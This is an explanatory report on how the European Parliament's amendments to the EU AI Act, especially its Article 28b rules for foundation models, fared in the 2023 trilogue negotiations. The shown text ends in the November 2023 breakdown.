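# Which European Parliament amendments to the EU AI Act survived the trilogue, and why

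## How the AI Act was negotiated and how to tell whether an amendment survived

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a handful of uses of AI, sets strict requirements for a longer list of risky ones, and has a chapter of rules for developers of large models that can be used for many purposes. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Member state governments agreed on their version in December 2022, the European Parliament voted for its own in June 2023, and negotiators merged the texts in closed talks that ended in December 2023. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Two years later a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it.

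Parliament entered the closed trilogue talks with a long list of amendments. Some became law nearly word for word, some survived in a weaker form, and some were dropped. Sorting them is hard because the Commission, Parliament and Council all worked on the same text, and two of them sometimes proposed the same thing.

### From a proposal to a law

The Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts the law. Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, must both approve an identical text to adopt it. The procedure allows up to three readings, but *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 term passed at first reading and none went to a third.

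The institutions reach that speed through trilogues, closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on one text. Trilogues do not appear in the EU's treaties. Officials began holding them informally in the early 1990s, and the institutions held 973 in the 2019–2024 term.

Parliament and the Council each enter the trilogue with a mandate, the text they have agreed to negotiate from. Parliament's mandate for the AI Act was the set of amendments the full house passed on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, before sending the file back to committee for the talks. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led its team as rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. The Council calls its mandate a general approach. Its presidency rotates among the member states and negotiates for all the governments. Spain held it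 in the second half of 2023.

The Council's general approach of December 2022 was only its starting position, and the Council revised its mandate as the talks went on. Before a session, the presidency writes to the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the governments' ambassadors to the EU sit, and asks how far it may move. The ambassadors gave it a revised mandate three times between July and October 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 24 November. In an earlier note with the same title, dated 25 September 2023, the presidency asked to give up an exemption for micro and small firms that use AI to score people's credit. It argued that the harm to people's rights would not depend on the size of the company.

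Negotiators work from a four-column document, a table with a numbered row for each clause. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate, and the fourth is filled in with the agreed text. Staff go through the rows in technical meetings, and for the AI Act they held ten between 18 July and 25 September 2023. They colour a row green when they have settled it, yellow when Parliament still wants to check it, and red when it needs a political decision. The politicians then confirm the green rows and bargain over the red ones. For the AI Act they met on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote, then on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October, and in a final session that began on 6 December and produced the deal.

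Twelve topics were still on the list for that last session, including the bans, the exceptions for police, fines, and foundation models (Parliament's term for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks). By then the presidency had added a fifth column for its own compromise proposals. It also treated some red rows as a package, telling the ambassadors that Parliament's demand for a fundamental rights impact assessment was closely linked to the bans and the police exceptions. The reason an amendment survived may therefore lie in a different row.

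The Commission takes part throughout. Officially it helps the Parliament and the Council to agree, though Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that it tends to defend its own draft like a party to the talks.

Once there is a deal, the ambassadors confirm the text and the presidency sends Parliament a letter offering to adopt it. Negotiators agreed on the 2026 amendment on 6 May, and the ambassadors confirmed the result and authorised the letter on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Members of Parliament may still table changes, but they rarely alter much because any change that passes reopens the negotiation.

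On 13 March 2024 Parliament adopted the compromise as its own "position", which, according to a footnote in that text, European Parliament (2024), replaces the amendments of June 2023. Researchers who look up Parliament's position on the AI Act may therefore find the compromise and mistake it for what Parliament originally wanted.

### The two texts that came before Parliament's

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), gives examples at each level. The Commission wanted to ban social scoring by governments and systems that manipulate people against their free will, such as a talking toy that encourages children to do something dangerous. It wanted to limit police use of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. High-risk uses, such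 as scoring exams, assisting in surgery, evaluating evidence for the police and checking travel documents at a border, would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the Commission proposed only light transparency duties for chatbots and no obligations for spam filters or video games.

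It also proposed nothing specific for models with many uses. The high-risk requirements depended on a system's "intended purpose", but a language model that drafts emails for one customer and screens job applicants for another has no single purpose. Most of the burden would have fallen on whoever turned the model into a hiring tool. The chapter on general-purpose models came later, and EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), from Parliament's research service, lists it among the changes the Council and Parliament made.

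The Council's version was drafted under four successive presidencies (Portugal, Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic), and ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December 2022. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), narrowed the definition of AI and excluded national security and defence from the law. It removed three uses from the high-risk list, including crime analytics, and added two. It also exempted a listed system from the high-risk rules if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision.

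They did name general-purpose AI, which they defined as systems meant for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. If such a system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its provider (whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) would have to meet the high-risk requirements. But the duty would start only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed follow-up rule that it writes under the member states' control. The act would set out how each requirement applied, and the Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt it. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

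This was strict on paper, and in one respect stricter than anything in the final law, because it allowed the whole set of high-risk requirements to be applied to general-purpose systems. But it postponed the question of which requirements a company can meet when it does not know what its customers will do with the product. Parliament wrote duties for foundation models directly into the law in its Article 28b.

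### Comparing the columns

An amendment counts as kept if the same duty binds the same actors in the final law. It is diluted if the duty is weaker or binds fewer actors, and dropped if no binding duty remains.

Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems. The Commission had asked providers to examine their data for possible biases, and Parliament added a minor clause requiring "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases". In the four-column document of September 2023, the Council's cell for this clause is empty, and the fourth column contains Parliament's words plus a short ending that limits the duty to biases the examination has found. Only Parliament had asked for the clause, and it is in Article 10(2) of the 2024 Act, so the amendment counts as "kept". Three other clauses from the same document had different outcomes.

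| Clause | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2022 | Draft agreement, September 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures against bias | None | Detect, prevent and mitigate it | None | Same, for biases the examination finds | Kept |
| Original purpose of data collection | None | Transparency for all data | None | Personal data only | Diluted |
| Outside experts and stakeholders in reducing risk | None | Involve them when relevant | None | None | Dropped |
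| Biases the examination must cover | Any possible bias | Those affecting health, safety or fundamental rights, or leading to discrimination | Those affecting health or safety, or leading to discrimination | Parliament's list | Largely in both mandates |

The Council's staff also print a "Text Origin" label under many of the agreed clauses, but counting these labels is an unreliable way to tell which amendments survived. The row on reducing risk is labelled "EP Mandate", although the agreed text drops Parliament's reference to experts and stakeholders. It keeps only Parliament's looser wording of the duty, under which providers must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", where the Commission had written "possible". The row on which biases to examine has the same label, although the Council had already asked for most of it, and both mandates were narrower than the Commission's original.

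The most common way to overrate Parliament's success is to credit it with changes the Council had already adopted. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of the June 2023 vote, covers at least six points that the governments had adopted half a year earlier. Both mandates extended the ban on social scoring beyond governments and protected people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Both put critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance on the high-risk list, exempted research, and gave people a way to complain to an authority. None of these was a concession by the Council, so every verdict on an amendment requires checking the Council's text in the third column.

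It is harder to tell whether an amendment survived when both mandates deal with a subject in different ways, as they did with general-purpose AI. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, the presidency wrote that the two approaches addressed different parts of the value chain (all the firms whose work goes into an AI system) but seemed to share the same concerns. For such subjects, it is useful to ask which features of the final rule only Parliament had requested.

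Matching clauses by number does not work well because each institution numbered its additions separately. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), an online comparison of the three starting texts, therefore matches them by subject. Its fourth column contains a compromise text that a language model generated, which is unrelated to what the negotiators agreed.

Finally, an amendment that largely survived the trilogue can still be weakened later, so a verdict on its survival needs a date. Parliament's mandate included an article on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to deal with AI systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the 2024 Act as requiring providers and deployers (organisations that use AI in their work) to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take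 measures to support its development, and the amended article, reproduced in *AI Literacy*, does not require them to guarantee any specific level.

### What each kind of source can show

The official text is the best source for what the law says, because even good summaries can contain errors. For example, EPRS dates the adoption of the Digital Omnibus to 29 May 2026, but the regulation itself, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. Official texts contain little information, however, about who gave way or why.

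The presidency's notes to the ambassadors record its offers, the order in which it made them, and sometimes a blunt remark that a demand of Parliament's would not be acceptable. However, they describe Parliament's positions from the Council's side, and they mostly refer to "delegations" without naming governments. After an inquiry that began in 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, criticised the Council for not systematically recording which member states had taken which position. For the views of a particular government, a researcher usually depends on non-papers (unofficial position papers that governments circulate) or on the press.

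A leaked draft shows the wording as it stood on a given day. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reported the best-known leak, in January 2024, when the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the 892-page four-column document. Anyone can use such a table to check, row by row, whether an amendment survived. It is much less useful for explaining why, and an early draft may contain wording that negotiators later dropped.

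Some negotiating documents become public because someone requests them. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled, in a case that Emilio De Capitani brought against Parliament, that an institution may refuse access to the tables of an ongoing trilogue only case by case and with good reason. A 2023 ruling went against the Council over documents from its working groups. According to Del Monte, a later Ombudsman inquiry concluded that the Council and the Commission still applied the exceptions too broadly. A gap in the public record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

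Registers of lobby meetings list who met whom, when, and on what declared subject, but not what they said. The number of meetings doesn't measure influence either. If the final text matches what a company wanted, the company may have persuaded someone, or several governments may have wanted the same thing anyway.

Press reports are often the only source for negotiators' motives, and their quality varies a great deal. Some journalists have read the documents. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*, for example, relied on a four-column document from the 2026 talks. Other journalists repeat what an unnamed diplomat told them, and a diplomat has reasons to present a defeat as a trade or to blame another government for it. When several outlets carry the same story, they may all have spoken to the same person.

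## How Parliament came to demand rules for foundation models, 2022 to June 2023

Parliament took a little over a year to develop its rules for foundation models, and it settled most of the wording in the last two months. Its two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, first tried to add machine-written text to the list of high-risk uses. They ended up with Article 28b, which placed duties on the companies that build the models, regardless of how customers use them.

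### Machine-written text as a high-risk use

The European Parliament's rapporteurs proposed treating text generators as high-risk before ChatGPT was released. Their first draft report, dated 20 April 2022, added two entries to the list of high-risk systems. One covered deepfakes, meaning fabricated audio or video of real people. The other covered systems that need little human input to write complex text, such as news articles, novels or scientific papers, that "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". The rapporteurs called these systems "AI authors" and justified both entries on the grounds that such systems could deceive people.

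The rapporteurs said much less about general-purpose AI. In the explanatory statement they wrote that the law should not exclude any type of system in advance, including general-purpose AI. They also wrote that a provider that, for objective reasons, could not meet a requirement should be able to agree with its customers on how to share the responsibility. So in the spring of 2022 they wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems but saw no need for special rules.

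The committees in charge debated the draft on 11 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. Daily Sabah reported that members tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the bill. General-purpose AI was contested in Parliament from that summer on, according to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying.

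Both rapporteurs also tabled narrower versions of their own entry on text. Tudorache and colleagues exempted systems used only for content that a human reviews and for which a person or company in the EU is liable or holds editorial responsibility. Benifei and colleagues exempted text that is part of an evidently artistic, creative or fictional work. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a newsletter from early 2023, reproduces both wordings.

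OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the ministers adopted the Council's general approach. ChatGPT did not immediately change Parliament's plans. In February 2023 Tudorache told Reuters that the bill would not deal in depth with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. "That's another discussion," he said. In *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee later contrasted the interview with what Parliament went on to do.

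But the entry on machine-written text was still under consideration, and it now had a famous example in ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the rapporteurs' proposal to March 2023, while the European Conservative dates it to February. The earlier date fits better, because the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had already attacked the idea by March. *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023) argued that Parliament would subject a low-risk tool to requirements meant for courts and police forces. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), objected that the entry "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

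It is doubtful that the entry would have covered ChatGPT. The newsletter argued that it would not, because people who type a question into a chatbot know that a machine is answering and read the answer before using it. That seems right for someone chatting with ChatGPT, but less convincing for a company that connects a language model to a news site and publishes whatever comes out. Even then, the entry covered systems by what they were "intended to be used" for, so the duties would probably have fallen on the maker of the publishing tool rather than the developer of the model.

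The newsletter also pointed to a drafting problem. The bill allowed the Commission to add new uses to the high-risk list only within eight areas, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The rapporteurs had placed their entry in a ninth area called "Other applications", which would have let the Commission add almost any use without going back to Parliament and the Council.

Other critics thought the high-risk list was the wrong tool because it did too little. In February, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the Act's whole risk-based approach was too limited for systems like ChatGPT.

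### From general-purpose AI to foundation models

On 14 March 2023 the rapporteurs presented a plan for regulating general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI* (Meyer, 2023) summarised it from a report by the news site Euractiv. Providers would have to submit their systems to external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produces a given output). They would also have to look for and reduce biases in their training data, and document any risks they could not remove. A company that substantially modified such a system would count as the provider of a high-risk system. A week later Tudorache promised rules for general-purpose AI "and foundational models in particular", according to Firstpost's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*.

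Most of what became Article 28b is recognisable in the March plan. The biggest change over the next month was in who had to comply, because the definitions changed. In March the rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. By May nearly the same words defined a foundation model, a term that Stanford researchers had coined. Parliament then redefined "general purpose AI system" more loosely, as a system that can be adapted to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", as quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*.

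The new duties applied only to foundation models. A general-purpose system not built on one had no duties of its own unless someone turned it into a high-risk system, a case Parliament covered in its article on the value chain.

Corporate Europe Observatory describes this as a retreat from high-risk requirements for all general-purpose AI and attributes it to lobbying by tech companies, which peaked in March. The timing fits, but the centre-right also openly opposed the high-risk label, and the rapporteurs wanted a text that every political group would back. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, praised the result for setting transparency and quality requirements without classifying the models as high-risk. Lobbying and the need for cross-party support could both have contributed, and the sequence of events doesn't show how much each mattered.

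The committees had planned to vote on 26 April, but members postponed the vote while they worked out what to do about ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four of the members and two other people close to the talks, and found that the group wrote its rules on generative AI in 11 days.

On 17 April the dozen members working on the bill signed an open letter calling for a world summit on advanced AI. The letter partly endorsed a warning that an organisation backed by Elon Musk had issued shortly before. On the same day Benifei and Tudorache proposed requiring companies with generative systems to disclose the copyrighted material they train on. Several groups supported the idea. Voss wanted to oblige companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but the others rejected that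 as too restrictive for a young industry.

Voss, who had objected to the high-risk label, also wanted the strictest copyright rule. He explained his position more fully on 24 April in an interview with Mangin (2023), *AI Act, Axel Voss says new specific legislation may be needed*. He thought Parliament was going too far overall and that the Council probably had the more practical approach. On the merits, he would have preferred a separate instrument for generative AI, but a new Commission proposal would take at least three years, so he accepted putting the rules in the AI Act. By late April, the disagreement was mostly about how strict the rules should be.

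The groups reached a deal on 27 April and agreed not to table rival amendments, with a partial exception for the EPP on biometric surveillance. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports only one significant late change to the rules on models, a requirement that developers design generative models in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Tudorache told Reuters that he was "positively surprised" at how easily members had agreed.

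The two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The text set fines for providers of foundation models at up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher (Digital Watch, 2023, *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote*). The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

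### What Article 28b required

Article 28b was Amendment 399 of the mandate, which the European Parliament (2024) later printed in the Official Journal. A provider had to comply with it before putting a foundation model on the market, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product or offered it as an online service. Paragraph 1 also covered models released "under free and open source licences", so a research group that gave its model away had the same duties as a company that charged for access.

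There were seven main duties, in points (a) to (g):

- (a) The provider had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to show that it had done so through design, testing and analysis, before and throughout development, "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts". It also had to document the risks that remained.
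- (b) It could train only on datasets under suitable data governance. In particular, it had to examine whether its sources were suitable and whether they contained biases, and take appropriate steps against those biases.
- (c) The model had to reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. The provider had to assess this by extensive testing, documented analysis and methods such as evaluation with independent experts.
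- (d) It had to use the applicable standards to cut energy use, resource use and waste. This part would start only when the standards were published. The model also had to allow its operators to measure and log the energy and resources it consumed.
- (e) It had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that downstream providers, the firms that build their own systems on the model, could meet their own obligations.
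- (f) It had to set up a quality management system, an internal procedure for ensuring and documenting compliance. Parliament allowed providers to experiment with how they did this.
- (g) It had to register the model in an EU database.

Providers also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model went on the market.

Paragraph 4 added three duties for foundation models used in generative AI. Providers had to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI system. They also had to train the model with adequate safeguards against generating illegal content, without harming freedom of expression, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data protected by copyright. The duties also applied to companies that specialised someone else's foundation model into a generative system.

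Parliament's Article 28b imposed lighter duties than the Council's general approach but made them harder to escape. The duties fell short of the full set of high-risk requirements, but they applied to every foundation model without a follow-up act from the Commission, and a provider could not avoid them by telling its customers not to do anything risky.

The article also had no size threshold, so a start-up with a small model had the same duties as Google. Only generative AI had extra duties, and that category depends on what a model produces, which is a poor guide to how powerful it is.

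Several of the duties were vague. Both references to independent experts follow the words "such as", which can mean that outside scrutiny was one option among several. The March plan for external audits had been firmer, at least as Meyer described it. Microsoft nevertheless asked governments that autumn to remove the references to independent experts, so it evidently did not consider them harmless. The copyright duty was difficult for a different reason, because a provider has to know which of its data is protected before it can summarise its use of protected works, and developers had collected much of their data from the open internet.

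### How far companies already complied

On 15 June, the day after the vote, four researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), a test of existing models against Parliament's text. They found that the large providers mostly did not comply.

The researchers counted 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's mandate and assessed the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information. Three of these concerned data, two computing power, four the model itself and three its deployment. Each provider was scored from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points. The researchers wrote the scoring scale themselves because Parliament had not specified what compliance would look like. Two of them scored every provider separately, and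 their agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All four then settled the differences in discussion.

The team assessed ten providers, each by its flagship model. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, AI21 Labs, the German company Aleph Alpha, the research group EleutherAI, and BigScience, the open project led by the company Hugging Face. Tech Brew (2023) listed some of the totals, and the Stanford team gave the range for the lowest three:

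| Provider and model | Score out of 48 | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face/BigScience, BLOOM | 36 | Open |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 27 | Restricted |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 25 | Restricted |
| Meta, LLaMA | 21 | Counted as open |
| AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha, Anthropic | Below 12 each | Anthropic's restricted |

Most providers did badly in the same four areas. Few disclosed the copyright status of their training data. Providers reported energy use and emissions inconsistently and rarely measured how their models performed under deliberate misuse. Many listed risks, but few described what they had done about them or whether it had worked. None of the ten explained why any remaining risks could not be reduced, which Parliament's text also required. Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that providers' silence about whether safeguards worked was the most worrying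 finding, because outsiders could not tell how risky some of the models were.

Open and restricted models fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing power, since it published nearly everything about how it had built its model. Google scored 11 out of 12 on deployment, which is easier to control when customers reach a model only through the company's own service. The maker of an open model has little idea where it ends up, because anyone can download it. Article 28b's coverage of open-source models was therefore less harsh on them than it may look, since they were already ahead on the disclosure duties.

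The researchers concluded that full compliance was within reach. They took the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement and got 42 out of 48, close to 90%. This is good evidence that for nearly every requirement, at least one provider already complied, but weaker evidence that one company could meet them all, because the score combines the strengths of a restricted release with those of an open one. The researchers acknowledged that open release makes disclosure about deployment harder, but judged that many providers could reach the high 30s or the 40s with plausible changes.

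The study also left out some of the most demanding duties because outsiders could not assess them, so the scores underestimate the work that all 22 requirements would have taken. The researchers have since added a note that the results reflect only June 2023, and that both the law and company practice have changed considerably. They also had a stake in the debate because they wanted transparency to come first in AI policy. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), they engaged extensively with EU legislators in the months after the study.

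One of their suggestions addressed the missing size threshold. They wanted providers to report how people used their models, for instance for medical advice or legal documents, but thought the rule might cover only the most influential providers. They drew on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest platforms.

### Too narrow for some, too heavy for others

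Civil society groups had asked for something broader. In April, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and other organisations published a brief that more than 50 people and institutions signed. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) sets out its arguments. The researchers wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI as a wide category, and recommended the Council's definition as a model. They wanted developers to have duties from the design stage onwards, because a firm at the end of the supply chain often can't see or repair a flaw in the training data. They also asked lawmakers to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer, and warned that companies would treat narrow testing rules as a box-ticking exercise.

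Parliament's text did well on most of these points. It put duties on developers, allowed no disclaimer and left the choice of testing methods open, but it did not adopt the wide category. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute gave Amazon's facial recognition service as an example of general-purpose AI unrelated to chatbots. Such a service would probably have fallen outside Parliament's definition of a foundation model. After the definition changed, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint, saying that Parliament covered such systems only "to a limited extent" and less broadly than in its earlier work.

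Some campaign groups were disappointed, but *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a position paper from the Future of Life Institute, backed Parliament for putting most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems. The institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, also argued that small European firms would gain from learning more about the models inside their own products.

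Companies objected that the duties were too heavy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would try to comply but would leave the EU if it could not, and later withdrew the threat. More than a hundred European companies signed an open letter, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, warning of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for anyone developing or using foundation models. The signatories feared Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the French start-up Mistral AI, was one of the letter's initiators. He wrote that the rules would in practice prohibit European language models.

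This last claim looks exaggerated given the Stanford scores. Hugging Face scored highest with an open model from a research collaboration, and its score came more from documentation than from expensive safeguards. The cost argument is stronger for the duties that the study could not test, such as reducing risks to democracy or involving independent experts throughout development. The letter was also right that the article made no allowance for a newcomer with a small budget.

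Companies disagreed about which institution's text was worse. Microsoft thought the Council's approach would class many low-risk general-purpose systems as high-risk. It welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted", but still wanted the copyright disclosure requirement removed. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses.

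## How the negotiators settled the rules on foundation models, June 2023 to May 2024

Negotiators barely discussed Article 28b during the summer of 2023. By mid-October they had a rough plan that put heavier duties on providers of the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy turned against it in November, and the talks on models stalled until the last session in December, when Parliament and the Council agreed on a tiered system. France tried once more to change the deal before the governments approved it in February 2024.

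### The first three sessions, June to October 2023

The session of 14 June was mostly a formality in which the three institutions set out their priorities and gave their staff a broad mandate to work on the whole bill. Spain took over the Council presidency from Sweden on 1 July and did nearly all of the bargaining.

Before the session of 18 July, staff worked through the duties of companies that make or use high-risk systems, and the rules on standards and conformity checks. In a note of 7 July, the Council of the EU's presidency asked the ambassadors for flexibility on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision. Parliament wanted every country to set up at least one, but the Council had left this optional. On 18 July the negotiators found a compromise on most of that chapter and confirmed some of the less controversial articles. Foundation models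 were not on the agenda. The presidency marked in red the rows that depended on them and left those rows for later.

In the Council of the EU's note of 25 September, the presidency again postponed foundation models, grouping them with the bans and the police exceptions as political issues to solve at a later stage. The agenda for Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October had three other contested subjects: how to decide whether a system is high-risk, which uses go on the high-risk list, and the scope of the law. The negotiators confirmed more of the easy articles but failed to agree on any of the three.

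Nearly four months passed before anyone proposed a compromise on foundation models, and the negotiators left all the hardest subjects for the autumn.

The Commission made the first proposal orally, in Strasbourg. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), citing the French news service Contexte, reports that every foundation model would follow good practices such as documentation, checks on sources and testing. Models with a significant impact would also face evaluation or outside audits. The line between the two groups was not settled, though one source thought size could be a criterion. Open Future, a think tank that works on open source and open knowledge, noted that it had suggested something similar in July.

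Neither Parliament's mandate nor the Council's included the two-tier approach. Parliament had varied its duties according to what a model produces, with extra ones for generative AI, and the Council had written about systems rather than models. According to a Parliament official quoted in TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, the Commission proposed the two tiers because the Council worried that Parliament's provisions were too broad. Spain then adopted the plan, and by November the press was calling it the Spanish approach.

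### The tiered compromise of October

Officials set out the plan in the Council of the EU's note of 17 October as "landing zones", outlines of a possible agreement without legal wording. The note contained three sets of duties, although people spoke of two tiers.

Every provider of a foundation model would have transparency duties. Before release, it would have to evaluate the model with standard protocols and document the model, its training and the results of internal red-teaming (attacks by its own testers to find weaknesses). After release, it would have to give downstream providers the information they needed and let them run their own tests. If someone raised an alarm about a model, the authorities could ask for the documentation.

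Providers of "very capable foundation models" would have many more duties. Outside testers would regularly attack the model, and the provider would give the results to a new AI Office, which would also vet the testers. The provider would need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones such as mass disinformation or a threat to public health. Once the model was on the market, independent auditors or researchers would check whether the provider met its transparency duties. The officials conceded that knowledge about systemic risks was still evolving, so they wanted providers to develop good practice through a voluntary code of conduct that the Commission would endorse.

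The third set applied to general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning products built on a foundation model and used by very many people or firms. The provisional thresholds were 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. The Digital Services Act uses the second figure to identify the largest online platforms. Providers of these systems would also have to submit to external red-teaming and run a risk system, even if the underlying model was an ordinary one.

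Deciding which models were "very capable" was harder. The officials meant models with abilities beyond the current state of the art that "may not yet be fully understood". Nobody had a reliable way to measure that, so they proposed going by the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. They gave no figure for the threshold, but it would match the best models they expected companies to release in 2024 and 2025. A provider whose model passed it would have to notify the Office and could then argue that the model was not "very capable". In exceptional cases, the Office could add a model below the threshold, for instance after scientists had flagged it.

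The definition was aimed at the next generation of models, so, taken literally, it might not have covered any on sale in October 2023. But The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The plan accepted the principle behind Article 28b, that model makers should have their own duties. Unlike Article 28b, it also made allowances for start-ups. It was stricter on outside scrutiny than Parliament's text, which had mentioned independent experts only as an example. But it applied the duty to reduce risks, which Parliament had placed on every provider, only to the top tier and to systems at scale. It also dropped the duties Parliament had proposed on energy use and quality management.

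The officials also fixed a weakness in the Council's general approach, which had let a provider avoid the high-risk requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. Such a provider would now have to detect and prevent those uses. The officials kept Parliament's requirement for a public summary of training content and added a duty to respect copyright holders who had opted out of having their work used for training.

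Enforcement would move to the EU level. The AI Office, inside the Commission, could demand documents, organise audits and, as a last resort, suspend a model. The officials suggested that levies on the largest providers could pay for the extra staff.

Hub France IA, an association of French AI firms, rejected the definition of very capable models as inadequate and impractical. It also complained that nobody had explained how companies should meet the basic duties, what would happen to their trade secrets, or how outside testers would be vetted. These complaints were reasonable, since the text was only an outline. The officials themselves wrote that the FLOP measure was based on very recent research that covered only language models, and they expected the Commission to replace it with better methods later.

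The negotiators discussed the plan in Brussels on 24 October. That evening they agreed on the mechanism for classifying systems as high-risk, which Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) treated as the main result. On foundation models, Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported headway, while the Council of the EU's note of 24 November records only that the negotiators explored possible compromises and did not agree on any. Both accounts can be true, because Parliament seems to have been willing to work with tiers, and the obstacle turned out to be inside the Council.

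### The breakdown in November

The governments had never formally agreed to the tiers. In October the presidency had asked the ambassadors only for "early feedback" on possible compromises, and it planned to request a new mandate once there was a legal text. Until then, its mandate on general-purpose AI remained the general approach of December 2022. When France came out against the plan, it upset a compromise that Parliament's negotiators had begun to count on, but it did not break with a Council position.

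On 7 November Spain circulated a more detailed enforcement proposal, which Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. The Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties of model providers, and it could require access to a model. For high-impact models it would have to use red teams, either internal ones or qualified outsiders.

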